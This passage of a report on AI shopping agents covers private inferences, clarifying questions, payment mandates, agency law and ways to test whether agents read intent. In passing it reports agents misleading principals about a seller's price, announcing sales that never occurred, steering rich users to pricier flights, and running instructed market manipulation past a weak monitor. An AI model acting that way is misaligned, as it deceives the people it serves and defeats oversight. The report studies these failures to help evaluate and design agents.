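| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

The method prevented many leaks, but agents using it also left more tasks unfinished. The improvement is much smaller if we count only sequences with no leak and every task fully done, and by that measure GPT-5.4 did worse with the method than without it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, most of the new task failures occurred where the agent without the method had not leaked anything either, so the extra caution prevented no leaks in those cases. The method also took about four times as long and used about three times as much text.

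Telling the agents to protect privacy changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in more tasks after the instruction. Huang and colleagues' prompt was much more effective against explicit disclosure. Their agents only had to write one reply from a short list of facts, whereas the agents in this study had to search a growing collection of messages and keep track of who knew what.

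The remaining failures show how hard it is to judge what a recipient can work out. In one, the agent wrote "medical hardship" instead of the diagnosis in a message to a hospital's billing office, which could look up the diagnosis in its own records. In half of the 200 failures the researchers classified, the agent included more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address when a ZIP code would do. Gemini models generated the test and judged the results, which may have favoured the Gemini agents.

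The agent that carries out the plan can still depart from it, because nothing in the software enforces the list of approved disclosures. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) is stricter and keeps the language model out of the decision. When someone requests documents, separate software applies explicit rules about who may receive what and on which terms. A persuasive message can't change the result, but people have to write the rules in advance, and a shopper deals with sellers and situations that nobody has listed.

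Both experiments with reported results measure only what information the agent discloses. An agent that recommended a $601 flight because of a pension email, and told nobody why, would pass both tests. To catch it, a test would have to compare the agent's choices with and without the information. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding information that the task doesn't need. This may be the best remedy, though hiding a single attribute can fail when others reveal the same thing.

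### Deciding a case

An agent, or the person designing one, could work through five questions before acting on a private inference:

1. Has the principal said something that settles the matter?
2. Would he expect the agent to use this source for this task? If the inference concerns something like health or religion, has he explicitly agreed?
3. How much would the inference improve the result, and what would it cost him if it were wrong?
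4. What could an outsider work out from the agent's choice or message?
5. Does the agent need to keep the inference afterwards?

If the traveller with the pension email asked for the cheapest flight, his savings are irrelevant. If he only wrote that he had a meeting in Chicago, and connected his inbox so that the agent could find the time and place, he would probably not expect it to read about his pension. A correct guess about his wealth might get him a better seat, but a wrong guess about what he wants could cost him $510, the difference between the $91 and $601 tickets in one of Priyanshu and colleagues' examples. The agent can show him both tickets and explain the difference. This requires no estimate of his wealth, so the agent has none to store or disclose to the airline.

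The man with the bad back asks for a comfortable bicycle for his commute. His request leaves room for the agent to consider his back, and doing so could keep him from buying a bicycle he later sells at a loss. If he told the agent about his back himself, he would expect it to take that into account. But if the agent learned of it from the physiotherapist's message, it would be using health data from a medical setting, and the company running the agent would probably need his explicit consent under the GDPR. Without that consent, the agent can ask him what makes a bicycle comfortable for him.

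If an agent buying a bicycle for someone infers that he has a bad back, it should ask the seller how high the handlebars go without saying why. A seller who knew that few bicycles suit him would have less reason to lower the price. Afterwards, the agent needs to note only that he likes upright handlebars, which wouldn't reveal his bad back because plenty of people with healthy backs like them too.

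## When to act on an inferred wish, when to ask, and how to record authority

An agent that asks its principal what makes a bicycle comfortable takes some of his time. If it asked about every detail, he might as well do the shopping himself, so it needs a rule for when to ask and when to act on its best guess.

### What a question is worth

The simplest rule compares the cost of a question with the expected cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread its principal, *L* the loss if it acts on the misreading, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

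p × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $200 ticket, and there is a 20% chance that it is the wrong one and therefore worthless. The expected loss from buying without asking is $40, so if a question takes $5 worth of the principal's attention, the agent should ask. For a $10 item with the same chance of error, the expected loss is only $2, so the agent should buy it without asking. At $5 a question, the agent should ask about the ticket whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2.5%, and about the $10 item only when it is above 50%.

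This assumes that the answer will reveal any misreading. If the agent has the wrong city but asks "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight?", a hurried "yes" won't correct the mistake. For the ticket, a question that catches only one misreading in ten is worth $4, less than it costs to ask.

The price is also a poor guide to how much the principal would lose from a mistake. If the principal can cancel the ticket for a $15 fee, the expected loss falls to $3 and the agent can go ahead. But if the flight is to a wedding, arriving a day late is a far greater loss than $200. Waiting for an answer can also lose the purchase, since somebody else may buy a used bicycle in the meantime.

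Principals also get tired of answering questions. Suppose an agent requests approval for 40 purchases a week, and its principal taps "yes" so quickly that he catches only one mistake in ten. If the agent asked only about the few largest purchases, he might catch nine in ten, and asking about the ticket would save $36 instead of $4. Each trivial question therefore makes the important ones less useful, and the $5 doesn't include that cost.

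*p* is the hardest number to estimate. The agent in Anthropic's market that bought a man the same snowboard he already owned had no reason to suspect a mistake, so this rule would not have made it ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes similar failures, in which an agent put an object in the wrong box without asking for the sorting rule missing from its instructions.

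### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

Most agents seldom ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents on tasks for varied personas, who left some requirements unstated. Most of the omissions were in tasks that called for information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

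Even a question on the right subject often didn't help. When agents asked about a missing requirement in an information task, they then met it in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements under the task's original wording. Across cases of the same task, four models did better when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five did worse.

The agents did respond to users' explicit wishes about being consulted. On tasks that required an action, they asked the user in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review it first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. In the review cases, they mostly asked for confirmation.

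Badly constructed questions may explain part of the problem. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. In trials where agents asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed.

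Training can improve the questions an agent asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers trained a model to favour questions whose answers affect the result and that a typical user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. The same two criteria would suit a shopping agent, since a bicycle buyer can say whether he rides up hills but may not know which gear ratio he needs. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model to ask questions raised its success rate on service conversations from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4. Both comparison models are now old, and the users in the software study were simulated.

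How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents requested clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. The agents never received answers, but *AM-Bench* estimated that answers would have helped most when a request left out its goal altogether. Without answers, agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often on such requests than on requests with an ambiguous goal. With answers, they would succeed an estimated 5.0 points more often.

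An agent can also ask too much. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted runs in which an agent had a clear task, changed nothing, and ended with a question. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also completed the fewest clear tasks. These results overlap, because a run counted as an unnecessary question only if the agent left the task undone.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

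A principal can also decide in advance how much to leave to the agent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a trading game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or refused.

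Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn. The table shows how much of the largest possible gain the groups achieved, and which arrangement people said they would choose if they played again.

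| Help available | Share of the largest possible gain | Share of people who would choose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19.3% |
| None | 53.7% | 21.4% |

People preferred the adviser, but groups did best with the delegate. The delegate's advantage over no help is uncertain because it was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.034) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without help also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to have help or go without it.

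The delegates proposed larger and more lopsided swaps that left both sides better off. Players with an adviser sent its recommended offer unchanged only 70.6% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues think the players' edits filtered out many of the best trades. Players who never used the delegate for their own offers also seemed to gain from offers from other players' delegates, though this result too was not significant after correction.

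The experimenters had assigned the value of every chip, so the agent had no unspoken wishes to misread. The results therefore apply most directly to cases where the principal's wishes are clear and the bargaining is the hard part. When an agent is buying a bicycle for its principal, his edits may spoil a good trade, but they may also correct the agent's wrong guess about his back.

### What a payment mandate contains

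When an agent buys something while its principal is away, the shop needs a way to know what the principal allowed. A mandate records what the principal has authorised the agent to buy, sell or agree to. Google announced its version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

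AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be "open", which means it sets limits on a future purchase, or "closed", which means it approves one particular order. If the buyer is present, he approves the finished order and the agent only passes the closed mandates on. If he is away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a longer procedure:

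1. The agent works out what its principal wants and drafts the two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows him the drafts. He confirms his identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent puts together an order, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
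4. The agent signs closed mandates, which tie the shop's record to the limits its principal approved.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against those limits and releases the credential.
6. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the order is the one it signed, and compares the order with the limits in the checkout mandate. It then takes the payment.
7. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

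Ordinary code has to perform all these checks, even at a company that uses language models for other work. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy a comfortable used bicycle from one of two shops by Friday, for at most $180.

| Part of the request | What the mandates can record | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most $180 | A range for the total payment | The company that supplies the payment credential |
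| From one of two shops | A list of permitted shops | The shop |
| A used bicycle | The listing numbers of acceptable bicycles, and a quantity of one | The shop |
| By Friday | A range of payment dates, or an expiry time | The companies that check the mandate, though only for the date of payment |
| Comfortable | Only the agent's choice of listings | Nobody |

The $180 limit would have stopped the $195 purchase described earlier. Price limits also reduced how far agents steered rich users towards expensive flights.

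A price limit can be sensitive because it may be the most the buyer would pay. AP2 puts it in the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't normally see. But the shop's payment processor may see it, and a shop can be its own processor. By the time the processor sees it, the price is settled, so the information would mostly help the shop in a later sale.

Under the related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), AP2 mandates work only if the shop and the agent's platform both list them among their capabilities. A shop can also require the buyer to return and confirm if it isn't sure it can provide what he wants, perhaps because he hasn't named a specific product.

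### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026 (Fourez 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It has two modes much like AP2's, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final details and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop, and the agent chooses the products and signs with its own key. *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* (The Paypers) reports that an agent has since used the scheme to buy a cup of coffee. A separate Mastercard product lets businesses set spending limits for their agents and enforces them at the time of payment.

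American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October. The customer approves instructions such as the shop and the maximum budget, and American Express then issues an identifier and a token that prove the approval. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that replaces the card number. The identifier and token also help check that the rest of the purchase matches what the customer approved. The framework had no live integrations at the time, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

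Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are developing a common way to identify trusted agents (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). A shop could then identify whose agent it is dealing with, but not what the agent may buy. EMVCo, which manages the card industry's common specifications, has proposed services for registering and retrieving what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*. Visa extended its own testing programme to merchants in November, with more than 140 participants (Business News This Week, *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*).

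### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate is good evidence that somebody granted the authority it describes and that nobody has altered the mandate since. A signature made with the principal's own key is more direct evidence of their approval than one made with someone else's. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign on a customer's behalf, and the shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the customer agreed.

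A principal's signature on a mandate doesn't prove that the mandate says what he wanted. In AP2, the agent decides what its principal wants and drafts the mandate, and he then signs the agent's interpretation of his request. The specification doesn't cover how the agent decides. If he asked for a comfortable bicycle and the agent listed three racing bicycles by item number, the shop will find that an order for one of them matches the mandate. A principal who signs without reading won't catch the mistake either.

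AP2's documentation gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A payment company can check the price, but someone has to decide which tickets count as "close to the main stage" and list them. Tearsheet gives a similar example, in which an agent books a "quiet hotel room under $250" that turns out to be beside a busy street.

American Express has promised to cover some errors of this kind. If a registered agent's purchase departs from what the customer approved, the company will cover the charge, but the customer must first try to return the item. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still describes this protection as a future service, and says that claims may fail when the customer's intent was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". A man whose agent buys an uncomfortable bicycle for $170 would therefore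 probably have no claim. The company would be more likely to pay if he had approved a mandate for upright handlebars and the agent had bought a racing bicycle.

An agent can ask about its guesses when it presents a mandate for approval. AP2 requires an agent that will buy in its principal's absence to repeat back what it thinks he wants. He will spot a misreading more easily if the agent separates what he said from what it assumed, for example, "You didn't mention your height, so I assumed a medium frame."

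### Authority in law

Agency law dealt with misread instructions long before software agents existed. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a human agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her principal wants, based on what he has communicated to her. Suppose a bicycle owner tells his agent that he wants "around $200, but use your judgement", and she sells for $185. Even if he privately meant to hold out for $195, her reading was reasonable, so she acted within her authority and the sale binds him.

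Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Suppose a buyer tells a seller, "My agent handles everything, so deal with her," and privately tells the agent to stop at $180. If the agent agrees to $195, she acts without actual authority. The seller can still hold the buyer to the deal if the seller reasonably believed, because of what the buyer said, that the agent could agree to that price. The buyer may then have a claim against the agent for disobeying him.

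If the seller had seen a mandate with a $180 limit, she could hardly claim she believed the agent was authorised to pay $195. Showing her the limit would therefore protect the buyer if the agent overspent, but it would also reveal how much he is willing to pay. A principal can approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, for example by keeping the bicycle once he knows what the agent agreed to.

These rules assume that the agent has beliefs a court can judge reasonable or unreasonable. Since the Restatement treats programs as instruments, courts can apply the rules to software only by analogy. Electronic-transactions law avoids part of this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act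 of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

The 1999 act lets people undo some of their own mistakes when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the mistake. It doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent misread them.

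Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) attributes an automated system's actions to its user. But the other party may not rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. A seller who receives an offer of $1,750 for a $175 bicycle should suspect a mistake. If the buyer's agent offers $175 for a bicycle in the wrong size, the seller has no reason to suspect one, so the buyer would probably be bound. The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

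In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that an exchange had been wrong to cancel trades in which a program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down in advance what it will offer.

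Firms that use agents may also have to compensate outsiders. Gabison and Xian discuss theories under which a principal is liable for choosing an agent carelessly, failing to supervise it, or controlling an agent that causes harm while doing its job. Under a negligence rule, a court would probably ask what checks a reasonable firm would have made, and a signed mandate would be only one of them.

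## Testing whether an agent has read intent correctly

Before customers rely on its agent, a firm can test how well the agent infers people's intentions. The firm needs several tests, because an agent can get a good result by luck, or can know what its principal wants and still fail to act accordingly.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score the agent's stated probabilities against the truth | Whether its confidence is justified | Whether it acts on what it believes |
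| Ask what someone believes, then watch what the agent does in the same case | Whether it fails because it doesn't know or because it doesn't use what it knows | How often such cases arise in real trade |
| Change one fact about the principal and repeat the request | Whether that fact changes the agent's choices | Whether the principal would want the change |
| Compare the agent's claims with the record | Whether it told its principal something false | Why it did so |
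| Repeat part of a simulated test with people | Whether the simulated results hold for them | How the agent would treat other kinds of people |
| Read the whole series of messages and trades | Patterns that no single trade reveals | What an actor intended, beyond doubt |

### Scoring the agent's confidence

Suppose an agent states, before each purchase, the probability that it has understood its principal, and the principal later says whether it had. The agent is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it says 90%, about 70% of the time when it says 70%, and so on. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell clear cases from doubtful ones. It is the average over all cases of

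(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. An agent that always says 90% and is right 70% of the time scores

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

If the agent said 70% instead, it would score 0.21. No other fixed number would do better, so the agent gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

Now suppose another agent reports 95% confidence for half of its purchases and 45% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. It is also right 70% of the time overall, but it scores 0.15 because its confidence separates the clear requests from the doubtful ones. If a question costs $5 and a misreading costs $40, an agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 12.5%. The agent that always reports 70% would have to ask about every purchase, while this one would ask about only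 half.

To compute these scores, someone has to know the right answer. A principal can say what he wanted, though seeing the purchase may have changed his mind. To test estimates of a seller's lowest acceptable price, the tester has to assign that price in advance, as Nisan and Noti did with their bidders' values. The test also needs enough cases. If an agent is right in 70 of 100 cases, its true rate is probably between 61% and 79%, which rules out 90% but not 75%.

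*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models how likely they were to solve each of 93 programming tasks. This tests how well models predict their own success rather than how well they read others' intentions, but both can be scored the same way. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an average probability of 92.9% and GPT-5.2 gave 63.2%, yet both solved 80.6% of the tasks. Four of the six models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by giving their average success rate for every task. When the researchers told the models how they had done on other tasks, the average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. A shopping agent might benefit in the same way from a record of how often its principal has corrected it.

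### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's beliefs and wishes and to predict what they will do as a result. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested it in language models with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay or report it. They then told the model that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Other stories involve hidden flaws in second-hand goods.

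| Model | Knows what the person is aware of | Predicts what the person does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score well below that suggests the model judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question sometimes helped a lot. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, but even with the reminder, only 42.2% of GPT-4o's judgments were correct.

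All these models are now old. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured the gap as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require applying that knowledge. For three small open models, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM but from −0.8 to 8.5 on another benchmark. Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% and 28.9% on SimpleToM's first two questions in this study, but Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for what appears to be the same model. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of accuracy separately, since an average would hide the difference.

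*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that require action. Agents in a simulated house have to move objects or open appliances together, but each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send few messages. Afterwards, they answer questions about what the other agents know. On the harder of two sets of tasks, seven models passed these questions in 45.0% of runs on average but completed the task in only 3% to 8%. Poor coordination caused 37 of 40 sampled failures. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

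On the easier set, by contrast, Gemini Flash completed the task in 42.5% of runs and passed the questions in 27.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. An agent can therefore be better at answering than at acting, or the reverse, depending on the task. The researchers generated the harder set mostly from examples that strong models had failed, which partly explains its low completion rates.

Juneja and colleagues kept a task in their test only if agents could complete it when they had all the private information. A firm could run the same check on a shopping agent by giving it a full written account of what the principal wants. If the agent still buys the wrong bicycle, something other than misreading him caused the mistake.

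Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they don't test whether a model adapts to a new partner. We expect a person who can predict someone's behaviour to use the prediction, but language models don't reliably do so. Riemer and colleagues therefore measure adaptation by the agent's regret relative to the best response to this partner:

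regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here *r*ₜ* is the reward from the best response in round *t*, and *rₜ* is the agent's reward. In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's moves with 96.8% accuracy, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

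Llama 2 is several generations old, but the method still works for newer models. Suppose a scripted seller starts at $200 and cuts her price by $10 after every refusal until she reaches $150. A buyer's agent that predicts every cut and still pays $170 has a regret of $20. The agents in the car negotiation showed a similar gap between what they knew and how they bargained.

### Changing one fact about the principal

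In a paired test, an agent gets the same request and the same goods twice, with one fact about the principal changed. The experiments on rich and poor travellers used this design. Pairing helps because prices vary a lot between requests, and comparing the two versions of each request removes that variation.

Suppose a tester makes eight requests for the cheapest suitable bicycle, each with a profile that says the buyer is rich and again with one that says he isn't. The rich version's price minus the other version's price is $0, $0, $10, $30, $0, $20, $40 and −$20. The average difference is $10. To find the uncertainty, the tester calculates the standard deviation *s* of the differences, here $19.30, and divides it by the square root of the number of pairs *n*. The 95% confidence interval is

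average difference ± t × s ÷ √n

where *t* is 2.36 for eight pairs and close to 2 for large samples. The interval runs from about −$6 to $26, so the agent may not be steering rich buyers at all. With 80 pairs and the same average and spread, it would run from about $6 to $14. Repeating one request ten times would not provide ten independent pairs, though it would reduce the random variation in that pair.

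Because a few large differences can dominate an average, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often one version scores higher than the other, counting a tie as half. In the bicycle example, the rich version costs more in four of the eight pairs and ties in three, which gives 5.5 out of 8, or 69%.

The tester should also run some pairs with identical profiles, to see how much the results differ by chance, and some with a change that should affect the result. If changing the buyer's height doesn't change the frame size, the agent may be ignoring the profile. As with the flights, it is easiest to say that wealth shouldn't have affected the choice when the buyer has asked for the cheapest option.

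Paired tests can also examine parts of an agent. Kostka and Chudziak switched their agents' written beliefs about one another on and off separately from those about the world. This tests whether writing down beliefs about others changes a team's results, not whether those beliefs are true.

### Why a good result is not enough

Suppose a bicycle is worth $180 to a buyer, and his agent tells him that the seller won't go below $165. He approves the purchase at that price and gains $15. But the seller never said this and would have accepted $150. A test that measures only the price would count the deal as a success. Agents have made false claims like this to simulated users, so a tester should compare what the agent tells its principal with the seller's messages, and score honesty separately from price.

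A good result can also come from a bad estimate. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auctions for the programming tasks, the overconfident Gemini 3 Pro Preview bid aggressively, won 84.6% of the auctions and made an average profit of $0.30 a task. None of the other five models made more than $0.08.

Automatic checks of the outcome can differ from the judgments of the people the agent serves. Many benchmarks count a customer-service task as done if the final database matches the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customers in one such benchmark and judged 33% of the conversations that passed this check to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those that failed it to be successes.

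### Simulated users and model judges

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. They combined conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

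Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be more polite and to volunteer more information. Volunteering information is a particular problem for tests of reading intent, because if a simulated bicycle buyer states his budget, his height and the hill on his route in his first message, the agent has little left to infer.

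Language models that judge conversations can also be too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than the participants did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. The participants were playing a role and were mostly English speakers in the United States, so real customers elsewhere may differ more from the simulators.

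*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

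*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Tarek Naous and colleagues in which models trained specifically to imitate users made assistants look much less capable. But a lower success rate doesn't prove that the simulated users are realistic. Four specialised simulators in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study also reduced the agent's success, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

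A tester can check a method for evaluating simulators by damaging a simulator on purpose and seeing whether the method detects the fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues created ten faults, such as changing the simulated user's goal, removing requirements or telling the user to approve broken work. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores even favoured the simulators that approved broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they designed both the faults and the method, so it still needs testing on faults that someone else has chosen. For a shopping test, a developer could remove the $180 limit from the simulated buyer's instructions and see whether the simulator's scores fall.

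Developers can use simulators to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. They can check a model judge by having people label a random sample of conversations, including ones the judge passed. If a judge flags failures in 10% of conversations, catches two-thirds of real failures and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is 15%.

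### Reading a series of trades

The operator of a marketplace also has to read intent, and may learn very little from a single transaction. Suppose one account in 1,000 on an auction site secretly bids for a seller to push up her prices. Such an account withdraws its bid in half of her auctions, while an honest bidder withdraws in 5%. One withdrawal raises the probability that the account is working for the seller from 0.1% to 1%. Withdrawals in all four of her auctions raise it to 91%, if an honest bidder's withdrawals are independent. They may not be, since an agent with faulty software could withdraw every bid it makes. To rule this out, the operator has to check whether the account also withdraws its bids on other sellers' goods.

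Intent is even harder to judge when several accounts work together. One may create an asset, another praise it and a third buy it, and each action can be legitimate on its own. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated an exchange where ten agents had manipulative or vulnerable roles. In half of the runs, a language model checked each agent's financial requests without seeing what the other agents had said. It blocked only 17.5% of the requests it classed as suspicious. The model didn't check messages, so agents could keep promoting an asset after some of their sales were blocked.

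Li and colleagues identified a scheme as manipulative only when they had all four pieces of evidence: control of the asset, promotion, a purchase by somebody else, and a later attempt by the organiser to sell. They also distinguished what agents attempted from what the account balances confirmed, and both from evidence that somebody had lost money. In one case, two agents announced sales that, according to the balances, had not happened. The agents were instructed to carry out the scheme, so the study doesn't show how often agents would try one unprompted.

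To detect such schemes, an operator needs records that link messages, requests and balances across accounts. These records may contain buyers' price limits and private messages, so the operator should restrict who can read them and keep them from sellers.
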